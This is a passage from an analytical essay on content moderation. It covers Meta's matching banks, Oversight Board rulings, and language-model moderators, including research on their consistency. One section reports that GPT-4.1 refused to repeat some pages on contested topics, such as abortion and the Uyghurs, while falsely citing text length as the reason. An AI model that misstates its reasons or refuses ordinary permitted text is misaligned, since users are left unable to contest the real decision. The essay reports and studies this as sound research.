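Meta had kept the first two posts and referred them to the Board itself. According to *Candidate for Mayor Assassinated in Mexico Bundle* (2024), Meta considered them difficult because they set safety and dignity against free expression. The Board could compare them with removed posts only because two users appealed.

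The Oversight Board concluded that Meta risks applying the allowance at random, because it weighs so many factors and has few ways to find the posts that qualify. Ordinary reviewers do not have the instructions or the power to identify and escalate such posts, so news outlets depend largely on cross-check or on contacts at Meta.

This explains why the bank deleted the fourth post while the first two got a second look. It doesn't explain why Meta refused to change the outcome, because the fourth post eventually reached staff who could grant the allowance. If Meta had sent every matched news report to the same experts, they might have rejected many for coming from little-known outlets. Better escalation would have given the fourth post a fairer chance of review, but the experts also needed a reason they could apply to outlets of any size.

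### Writing the exception into the rule

The Oversight Board preferred to change the rule, as it had proposed three weeks earlier in *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024). That ruling covered three Facebook posts about the attack at a Moscow concert venue on March 22, 2024, in which gunmen killed at least 143 people. Two of the posts contained a bystander's video, and a matching bank removed each within minutes, before it had 50 views. The bank did not detect the third, which contained a still image of the attack, and human reviewers removed it the next day, after about 6,000 views.

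The bank removed two posts without a strike, but the user whose post it missed received a strike and couldn't create content for 30 days. Meta withdrew the strike after the Board selected the case. All three captions condemned the attack or expressed support for the victims.

A majority of the Board thought the posts deserved the newsworthiness allowance. The attack was front-page news around the world, Russia's government controls much of the country's media, and the people being shot were hard to identify. A minority would have put the dignity of the victims and their families first. It pointed out that the attack had received wide coverage and users could have discussed it without showing the most graphic moments.

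The Board asked Meta to allow third-party footage of the moment of an attack if it meets these conditions:

- The victims are visible but not personally identifiable.
- The user shares it to report news, condemn the attack or raise awareness.
- A warning screen covers it.

In the Mexican ruling, the Board repeated this recommendation and said the exception would produce the right outcome for all four posts without the allowance. But Cabrera Barrientos was clearly identifiable. The Board answered that he was a public figure at a public event and that the video didn't humiliate him. That is a sensible reason to extend the exception, but the Board's recommended wording left the condition about identifiable victims unchanged. If Meta copied that wording into its rule, all three news posts would still break it.

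In the Moscow ruling, the reasoning fits the Mexican case better than the recommendation does. The reasoning suggests removing footage that shows identifiable victims "in degrading circumstances" or especially vulnerable victims, such as hostages and children. Since a candidate shaking hands at a rally fits neither description, a later panel that followed the reasoning would keep the three posts, but a reviewer who followed the recommended clause would remove them.

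### Meta's response

Meta restored the Moscow posts but didn't commit to the exception. In January 2025, Meta promised in *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024) to assess whether the exception was feasible. It worried that attackers' supporters would reuse the footage to glorify the violence, and that warning screens would be hard to add at scale in an area where it normally deletes content. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing feasibility, and called the change technically complex and hard to combine with a rapid response in a crisis. The published rule still contained the ban in late November 2026, two years after the recommendation.

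The technical objection is partly sound. As the Board pointed out, a bank can put a warning screen on every copy of a video. But it can't read the captions, and checking thousands of them in the first hours after an attack is much slower than deleting every copy.

Meta did change its approach in another way. It told the Board that for some time after an attack, it would remove all the banned footage without issuing strikes, whatever the caption says. Later, it would remove only posts that glorify or support the attack. This gives Meta time to respond to a crisis and eventually lets people document the attack. But news reports lose their footage during the days when people most need them, which in Mexico were the last days before an election.

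### When repeated exceptions should become a rule

One exception is weak evidence that a rule needs a new clause, because the facts of the case may be unusual. The evidence is stronger when different posts get the same outcome for the same reason. The Board's rulings on a wounded man in Sudan, a church attack in Nigeria, the Moscow attack and the Mexican assassination all favored keeping violent footage up behind a warning screen when it informed the public. Together, the four rulings were strong evidence that the rule needed a clause for such footage.

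Frequency also matters, because specialists can handle an unusual post every week or so, but an attack that makes the news produces many similar posts within hours. Meta gave allowances to two posts about Cabrera Barrientos and to their reshares, but deleted every other post that matched its bank. Some of the deleted posts presumably came from other newsrooms and had adequate captions.

The reason also has to be one an ordinary reviewer can recognize. Reviewers can apply "posted to report or condemn" if users must make that purpose clear and unclear posts are removed, as the Board suggested. "The public interest outweighs the harm" would be unworkable because it would give the specialists' whole task to thousands of people who have a few seconds for each post.

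The Moscow clause shows the danger of writing a rule too early or basing it too closely on one case. Its condition about identifiable victims came from blurry footage, and it failed on the next major case 23 days later. It would be better to write down only what the cases agree on, such as the purpose and the warning screen, and let specialists keep deciding about identifiable victims until a pattern emerges. The minority in the Moscow case would object even to that, because if no newsworthy purpose can justify showing someone's death, more decisions allowing it would only repeat the mistake.

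The Board also said Meta could apply the exception only on escalation. News outlets would then know what to argue, but outlets without access to the specialists would still lose their posts. Meta is considering a similar arrangement for videos of adults hitting children, where the Board recommended an exception for posts that condemn the abuse and don't identify the child. The Board has also asked Meta to publish its existing exception for some images of bare-chested Indigenous women.

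Such clauses are still needed. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, from September 2026, again concerns graphic videos that Meta removed from Instagram even though users had shared them to raise awareness.

### The Colombian police cartoon

The matching bank entry for the Mexican video was correct under Meta's rule, but an entry in an older case was a mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing in the style of the national police crest that shows three officers beating a person on the ground. A user posted it in September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing. The drawing broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organizations, and Meta removed the post in January 2022, when only three people had seen it.

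Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so the safeguard evidently failed. Meta then used the bank to remove other copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank. The 215 appeals are only a lower limit on the number of removals, because many people don't appeal. Meta gave the Board the total but barred it from publishing the figure.

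The user whose case reached the Board had also appealed to Meta and lost. Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one on violence and incitement, and later admitted that this was also wrong. The case was presumably one of the five failed appeals. The users who won got their posts back and had no reason to go to the Board, so if Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the Board might never have learned of the faulty entry.

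The removals and successful appeals triggered Meta's alert for such mistakes, which notified an engineering team at around the time Meta removed this post. Nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board asked about the case a month later. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals only after the Board's question.

Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), described an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams were expected to adopt. After a small number of successful appeals, it pauses the entry until somebody has reviewed it again. This is better than an alarm because removals stop even if nobody reads the alert. Five successes in the first five appeals would have been ample reason to pause the cartoon's entry. If reviewers wrongly grant one in ten appeals against a correct entry, and decide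 independently, the chance that the first five all succeed is 1 in 100,000.

Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would mislead. A single percentage might, but Meta could publish it and explain its limits. Without any figures, outsiders can't tell whether the cartoon was a rare accident. CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, had also commented on the case that it was unclear whether Meta's banks included entries from a database of terrorist content shared by technology companies. If they do, a mistake at one company could remove posts at another.

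### Copying an outcome and following a reason

A matching bank consistently treats every copy it recognizes the same way, but it can fail to recognize others. After Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, was shot in September 2025, videos from several angles spread quickly. Nearly two days later, Semafor still found some on X, Bluesky and Meta's Threads, many without a warning label. A bank needs a separate entry for each new angle, while a reason such as "this shows the moment of an attack" covers them all.

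More entries wouldn't have helped with the Mexican posts, because nearly identical footage needed different outcomes. If Meta had moved the video to an "ignore" bank, where it stores permitted content to keep its systems from removing it, the fourth post would have stayed up. The third post, which linked to Telegram, might have stayed up too, along with any post that celebrated the killing. Meta avoided this by extending its allowance only to reshares of the first two posts, which carried the original captions. That protects more of the context, but it didn't help a newsroom that wrote an equally good caption of its own.

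Applying the reasoning from an earlier case can also lead to a different outcome. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Oversight Board required a warning screen, although it had allowed an image without one in an earlier case about a Russian poem. It did so because the Nigerian footage was much more graphic and showed some of the victims' faces. A system that copied the earlier outcome would have shown the video without a screen.

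The Colombian appeals went wrong because the reviewers' decisions had no effect on each other or on the bank. If the first successful appeal had counted as a precedent, the next reviewer would have had a reason to restore the cartoon, and the user who lost could have pointed to the ones who won. Instead, the bank entry outweighed 210 decisions against it. In a court system, only a higher court's ruling could survive so many contrary decisions from lower courts, but this entry came from staff at the same level as the reviewers who contradicted it.

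A more useful entry for the Mexican video would record why the footage is harmful, which captions justify keeping it, and that a link to an uncensored copy counts against a post. A reviewer or an AI moderator that reads the caption could use that information, but software that only compares files couldn't use most of it.

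## AI moderators that read the written policy

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read both a caption and the rule that applies to it. A platform can put its written policy into the model's prompt, the text the model receives, and ask the model whether a post breaks that policy. In 2026 Meta began handing much of its reviewers' work to language models.

### From policy to decision

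OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two moderation models that anyone can download. The platform puts its written policy in the prompt, so when the policy changes, it only has to edit the prompt. Older moderation models, called classifiers, learn from thousands of posts that people have marked as acceptable or not. They aren't given the policy, so the platform has to retrain them whenever the policy changes.

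Suppose a news outlet posts the words of a protest chant that includes a slur. Moderation then works like this:

1. The platform writes a policy that defines slurs, lists what to remove and what to allow, and names the possible labels.
2. Its software sends the policy and the post to the model.
3. The model writes out its reasoning, for example that the chant contains a slur but the outlet is quoting the marchers.
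4. The model gives the post a label.
5. The platform's software removes the post, keeps it or sends it to a person.

OpenAI leaves the last step to whoever uses the model, so the platform decides whether the model can make exceptions. If the policy allows slurs in news reports, the model only has to apply that clause. If the policy tells it to keep any post whose public interest outweighs the harm, the model has the same discretion as Meta's specialists. A more cautious platform could add a label for posts that break a rule but may deserve an exception, and send those posts to a human reviewer. This would address a weakness the Oversight Board found at Meta, where ordinary reviewers weren't told how to spot such posts.

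Past decisions still influence a model that reads the written policy. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The model learned from the experts' decisions, as Schauer's cook learned from the egg, but it isn't bound to follow any of them.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the computing power. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster models to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. If a platform did the same, a mistake by the smaller model could keep a post from being compared with the policy.

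### How far Meta has gone

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on contractors such as Accenture and more on tools built on language models. Meta (2026) described this as a change over "the next few years", but it seems to have happened faster. By June, language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review that year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). For some types of content, Meta may cut human review by more than 90%. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% to 2025.)

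Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But in a Guardian report summarized in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees describe "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and systems that miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a highly nuanced case.

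Both accounts could be true, because rare cases have little effect on an average. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in a sample of posts and the models make 870. If 40 posts in the sample deserved an exception, the models could wrongly remove all 40 and still make fewer mistakes overall. To learn how well the models handle exceptions, Meta would have to test them separately on posts that its specialists decided to keep.

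Under Meta's published procedure, specialized teams still decide on newsworthiness allowances, but they depend on reviewers to escalate posts. Meta doesn't appear to have explained what happens when a model replaces the reviewer. Unless the model is instructed to escalate, a post that deserves an allowance is less likely to reach the specialists.

It is also unclear how often a person reviews an appeal. The Financial Times reported that human reviewers usually handle appeals. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta had said in March, according to OnMSFT, that human experts would oversee its systems, especially for high-risk decisions such as account appeals. But they could oversee the systems without reading each appeal.

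Less is known about other large platforms. Neil Fasching, who compares moderation models at the University of Pennsylvania, told its Annenberg School for Communication that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use. He thought it "highly likely" that they were using or seriously considering systems like the ones he had tested. The chat platform Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, but that doesn't mean it uses the model to moderate.

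### One post, several models

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, which the systems scored from 0 to 1. The systems included OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and an insult, sometimes followed by a call to act.

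For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 for Mistral's. Part of this gap may come from the tools' different scales. OpenAI's tool flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's had a cutoff of 0.629, so if a sentence scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's tool would flag it.

The results for praise that contains a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people", are harder to explain away. For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142, far below its own cutoff. The two systems evidently differed in whether they treated a slur as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence. A moderator faces much the same question with a slur in a protest chant.

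Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each model would treat as hateful by default. A written rule about slurs would probably remove much of the disagreement between the models. The models they tested are also old, and current ones may well agree more.

But a written rule doesn't guarantee that models will agree either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule that a reply must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in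 more than 85%. Most moderation rules are more specific than that, although "public interest" is nearly as vague.

A platform that uses a single model avoids these disagreements until it replaces the model. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and then told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Identical posts reviewed before and after such a switch could get different outcomes under the same written rule.

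### One model, several days

A model's behavior can also change without a switch to a different model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics. They ran the tests about every two weeks in the summer of 2025 and counted refusals. The results show how stable a model's behavior is when the input stays the same, though they measure what a model will write, not how it would judge somebody else's post.

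Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but the rates for some topics changed sharply. GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages about Israel's global image on August 18 and 60% on September 1, while GPT-5 had no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion, which raised its refusal rate for that category from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers noted that both topics were in the news but could only speculate about the cause.

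They then sent some of the requests to GPT-4.1 again, 100 times each. It always refused the page "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular tests. That page was a close call, a case that the same decision-maker decides differently on different occasions.

Close calls make it hard to detect a real change. An unchanged model with a 75% chance of refusing a page would give mixed results in three single tests 56% of the time. Repeating the test helps both auditors and platforms. If a moderator runs the model five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of refusal rises from 75% to 90%. The platform could also send posts with split votes to a person.

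Dai and colleagues also found that the models' stated reasons were unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. For instance, it refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long, but it repeated longer pages in more than 380 other instances. It still refused some texts as too long after the researchers shortened them. A user who received such an explanation from an AI moderator would waste an appeal disputing the wrong reason.

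A platform that uses a downloadable model can keep using the same copy, and an auditor can test that copy later. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. If a platform used one of these policies unchanged and named its model version, an outsider could run past posts through the same system and see which ones received a different decision. An outsider can't do this if the policy is private and the developer updates the model without notice.

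### Settling a contested term

Even a model that always gave the same answer would have to interpret terms such as "hate speech" and "public interest". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate meanings and a model applies one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about the meaning.

One of their examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge asked a language model, which answered yes or no depending on the prompt and gave a tidy explanation each time. Normally a judge would compare several definitions, choose one and publish the reasons. The losing side could then attack those reasons on appeal, and a later court could distinguish the case. A model's answer also settles the question, but it can look like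 a fact about the word, so people may not notice that it involved a choice they could contest.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle on one reading of ambiguous rules all the time. They think models are different because they are cheap enough to apply one reading everywhere, people tend to treat their output as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. The last difference is clear when models are compared with courts, but much less clear when they are compared with platforms. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on a post also decides what "public interest" means without telling anyone, and YouTube's reviewers worked from examples that uploaders couldn't see. A model that writes out its reasoning at least gives the user something to examine, if the platform keeps that reasoning and shows it to them.

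The argument about scale is stronger. When 15,000 reviewers read a vague word differently, users get inconsistent results, but the disagreement is also a sign that the word is vague. If one model reads it the same way every time, there is no disagreement to reveal the vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would therefore have the same concern even if all five models in He and colleagues' experiment had agreed.

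Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system, presented by the content policy specialist Dave Willner, that tries to recover this information. The model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the policy's writers, who can clarify the text. This is a practical way to find posts that need human judgment, though it misses any that the model misreads the same way under every paraphrase. They also suggest asking the model whether a new post is more like an example that the platform allowed or one that it prohibited, which is close to how a common-law judge works. But they warn that precedent can turn an early reading of a policy into the only one, and point out that some judges decide cases narrowly to avoid this.

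### Borrowing rules of interpretation from the law

Courts reduce disagreement over vague statutes partly by agreeing on how to read them. A textualist judge follows a law's wording closely, while a purposivist asks what the law was for. If a rule bans nudity, a textualist would remove a photograph of a stripped prisoner, but a purposivist might keep it. Judges also use narrower principles called canons.

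He and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 instructions for language models. Without any instruction, all five of their models leaned towards broad readings on average, but the tendency varied from rule to rule. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy. If a share p of the interpreters finds that a reply complies with a rule, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five models gives 0.72.

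In one experiment, all five models judged 5,000 conversations under the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, with every model given the same instruction each time. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about benefiting humanity. A platform would have to test which instruction suits each rule, and its choice would partly determine which posts stay up.

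Another experiment rewrote the rules instead. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once with each instruction. These were the results on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original rule for a reply | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
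| respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

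These are large improvements for such small edits. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. But the first three edits seem to weaken the rules. A reply about a cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but it clearly follows the new one because it doesn't promote torture. Some of the increased agreement probably comes from the rules being easier to satisfy. The experiment also used only one model as the judge, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

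Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this approach treats disagreement as noise, when it may reflect reasonable differences about values. Their objection is fair for a phrase like "humanity's benefit", but a platform has to either keep a post or remove it, so someone has to settle the disagreement. A published clarification settles it more openly than a model's unexplained choice, because users can read the clarification and object to it.

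### What developers say about judgment

A platform's policy and the developer's own documents about how its models should behave both shape a general-purpose model's decisions. The two best known of these developer documents deal with judgment differently.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The 2023 version was mostly a list of short principles, but the new one explains Anthropic's reasoning at length and relies mainly on judgment, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic favors judgment mainly because rules can't anticipate every situation, and because training a model to follow a rule even when doing so helps nobody might teach the model a bad general lesson, such as that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Anthropic concedes that rules are more predictable and make violations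 easier to spot. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent.

OpenAI's Model Spec is structured more like a rulebook. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. It also states that models should respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a forum's policy bans slurs and doesn't mention news reports, a model that follows the Model Spec should consider what the forum's owners were trying to achieve, which could lead it to make an exception.

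The Model Spec contains many worked examples, each with a request, a better and a worse response, and often a comment on the difference. They resemble YouTube's training examples, except that anyone can read them. But OpenAI wrote them to illustrate its rules, so they aren't decisions about real cases. Anthropic's constitution discusses some hypothetical situations too. Neither document records occasions when a model departed from the wording of a rule.

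Without such a record, an outsider has no good way to check the judgment that both companies rely on. If a model removes one news report that quotes a slur and keeps another, it may have responded to a relevant difference between them, or it may have decided a close call inconsistently. An outsider can't tell which from the written rule, because both documents allow a model to look beyond the wording. Schauer's search-warrant case raised the same problem.

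A moderation model already writes out its reasoning, so it could leave a much better record than a busy reviewer with little extra work. The platform would have to store that text with the post, the outcome, and the versions of the policy and the model. An auditor could then look for similar posts with different outcomes and test whether the stated reasons predict the decisions. But if the prompt contains only the policy and the new post, the model has no access to these records, and an earlier exception gives a user no claim to the same treatment.

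## Do past decisions guide AI moderators better than written rules?

A platform could build a case library, a store of past decisions that an AI moderator searches before it decides a new case. The cases it finds go into the prompt, either alongside the written policy or instead of it. Researchers have tried this on Reddit comments, sentences covered by Facebook's hate-speech policy and posts from the social network Bluesky. Past decisions helped a great deal in some of these tests, made almost no difference in others and sometimes made the moderator much worse.

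### Building a library from invented cases

A library doesn't have to consist of real decisions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed to build one from scratch. The group, mostly from the University of Washington, wanted to guide chatbots rather than moderators, and used legal advice as its example. The method has four steps:

1. **Seed cases.** The researchers collected 33 questions, many of them from Reddit's legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy the company needs.
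2. **Expert dimensions.** In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer suited each question, from a refusal to detailed advice. They also named the facts that their choice depended on, such as whether the game had underage users.
3. **Generated variants.** GPT-4 rewrote a seed case by changing one of these facts. In three versions of the game question, the company's advertisers collect no data, collect data for themselves, or collect it and share it with the company.
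4. **Public judgment.** Crowd workers rate how appropriate each answer is, and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also correct variants that make no sense.

A platform could do the same for exceptions. It could start with the photograph of the stripped prisoner, vary whether his face is visible, whether he agreed and who posted the picture, and ask people which versions should stay up. Real cases usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Changing one fact at a time would make that clear. It would also produce cases where an exception is refused, which Meta's four published examples lack.

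However, the variants only cover facts that the experts thought of, while real cases have the advantage of including facts nobody anticipated. The ratings also come without reasons, so if the public gives an answer 4 out of 5, a later decision-maker doesn't know why. Feng and colleagues described how to build a repository but didn't test whether it improved a model's answers.

### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

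The main theoretical argument for cases is that people can often agree on them when they can't agree on anything more general. Caputo takes this from Sunstein, who calls such outcomes "incompletely theorized agreements". A pacifist may want the photograph of the prisoner to stay up because it shows what war is like, and a retired officer may agree because he thinks soldiers should obey the laws of war. They would find it much harder to write a definition of "public interest" together.

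Sunstein also thinks that broad principles restrain decision-makers less than cases do. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Holmes upheld forced sterilization. Holmes used analogies, but Sunstein thinks he was really reasoning from the general welfare, a principle broad enough to justify the result he preferred. "Public interest" is about as broad, so a moderator with only that phrase to apply could justify most outcomes.

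The obvious objection to relying on past cases is that somebody has to decide which similarities count, as with Schauer's handbags, and the cases themselves don't settle that. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church as an example to his son. The boy can't tell just from watching which parts of his father's behavior to copy.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin fills this gap with principles. In his view, a judge looks for interpretations that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. "Keep evidence of war crimes" and "keep whatever newspapers post" might both fit a platform's earlier decisions about war photographs. Dworkin's judge would ask which is the better principle and presumably choose the first.

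Sunstein argues that firm convictions about particular cases deserve priority over general theories, and that people arrive at modest principles by making their judgments consistent with each other. But he later conceded that reasoning by analogy between cases also needs some theory. Caputo therefore recommends combining cases with principles. People would choose principles for an AI system, then decide sample cases to show what those principles meant. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same outcome in a case, that outcome would be treated as settled in later decisions.

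Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington researchers, would let the relevant similarities emerge from many generated variants, whereas the researchers ask experts to name the similarities. His approach avoids giving a few experts too much power, but it gives some of that power to the model that writes the variants.

Software made much of this choice in the tests that follow. It turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places posts with similar content close together, and retrieved the nearest past cases. This is fast, but a news report that quotes a slur may be closer to an insult containing that slur than to any other news report.

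### Large gains on Reddit

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared precedents with written rules, both for people and for a model. Their final version appeared in August 2025. The precedent method works as follows:

1. Software retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new post.
2. A person or the model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable, which is distinguishing without giving a reason.
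3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the outcome. In a tie, the closest case decides.

A moderation system called CaseLaw also lets precedents vote.

Some of the test posts were comments from three Reddit communities, including r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. For these comments, the correct answer was what the community's moderators had done with the comment. For the other posts, the task was to rate toxicity from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from people with similar experience of online abuse. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers from matching groups, and ran the same comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points.

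| Group | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, and all except the two for r/AmItheAsshole are statistically significant, but some are based on very little data. The human participants judged comments in batches of ten, and only one batch came from r/Coronavirus, so the human result for that subreddit is based on just ten comments.

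After marking the precedents, the participants also gave a final decision of their own, which could differ from the vote. In the four groups with significant gains, these personal decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had used the written rules. The participants had read the same cases either way, so the improvement came from having to follow them. Schauer's cook, who merely learns from the last egg, would have done no better than someone with a recipe. (In r/AmItheAsshole it was the other way round. Personal decisions beat the rules by 20 points, and the vote brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's leniency towards ambiguous posts has something to do with its unusual results.)

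In the Reddit results, accuracy means agreement with the community's own moderators, who supplied both the precedents and the correct answers. If moderators routinely remove a kind of joke that their guidelines don't mention, someone who follows the precedents will score better on those comments than someone who follows the guidelines. The experiment therefore shows that past decisions predict moderators' behavior better than the guidelines do, but it can't show that the moderators were right. If they had routinely removed comments that criticized them, following precedent would have meant removing those comments too.

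The test also shows how little guidance a model may get on what counts as similar. Under the prompt for the Reddit comments, a past decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, and as Sunstein would point out, any two comments have some similarities. GPT-4 Turbo must have used a narrower idea of relevance, which worked fairly well but was never written down. The prompt also included the moderator's past decision, which may sway a model in a close call.

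### Almost a tie on Bluesky

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and newer models may get more out of a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal sets: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, unlabeled posts that resembled these, and posts from verified organizations such as universities and news media. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third decided where they couldn't agree.

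In the written-policy condition, a model received about 3,000 words of definitions, principles and detailed rules, including exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers put together some of the details from other documents. In the example condition, the model received only the short definitions, ten past posts for each of nine harm labels, and ten safe posts.

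Majumdar and colleagues scored the models mainly by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged posts that really break a rule. Recall, R, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. On the random posts, Gemini with the written policy had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. With the best set of examples, its precision was 0.53 and its recall was the same, for an F1 of 0.59. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed most of the harmful posts.

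Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) broke a rule. With so few, the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 amounts to roughly one more harmless post flagged, so the result is a tie.

Examples tied with the written policy but cost more to use, because the example posts often contained images that the model had to process. They made the benchmark 2.7 times as expensive to run with Gemini and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6, from about $63 to $2,001. Gemma 4, the best of the open models, slowed to about ten posts a minute. A library of violations also contains a lot of material that AI companies try to block. With examples in the prompt, Google's filter rejected 11.4% of requests to Gemini about posts that Bluesky had labeled, compared with at most 0.7% under the written policy.

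### When the most similar cases mislead

The way the researchers chose the examples made a much bigger difference than this. They tried three methods, and for ten models together they measured how many harmless posts in the random sample the models wrongly flagged:

| Examples for each label | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Prototypical: closest to the average post with that label | 13.6% |
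| Random | 17.2% |
| Contextual: closest to the new post | 28.7% |

The most similar past cases produced twice as many false alarms as prototypical ones, although a lawyer would expect them to be the most useful. The number of posts that the models wrongly called "rude" rose from 523 to 1,247. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models matched superficial features, such as particular words or images, instead of the content that made the earlier posts violations. Gemini was much less affected and flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts under every method.

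Even the prototypical examples made Gemma 4 somewhat too strict. Bluesky had labeled 27 posts that Gemma kept under the written policy but flagged when it worked from examples. The human judgments supported keeping 22 of them.

### Disputes that the policy doesn't settle

The detailed policy also had a weakness, because models could cite different parts of it for opposite verdicts. Bluesky's "rude" label covers crude or disrespectful posts "without constructive purpose". The detailed policy exempts harsh posts that contain real criticism, and crude language that isn't an attack on anyone. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5, another open model, called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. One such post directed a string of obscene insults at a politician, apparently Donald Trump. Gemma classed them as personal attacks without political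 substance, while Qwen classed them as harsh criticism of a public figure.

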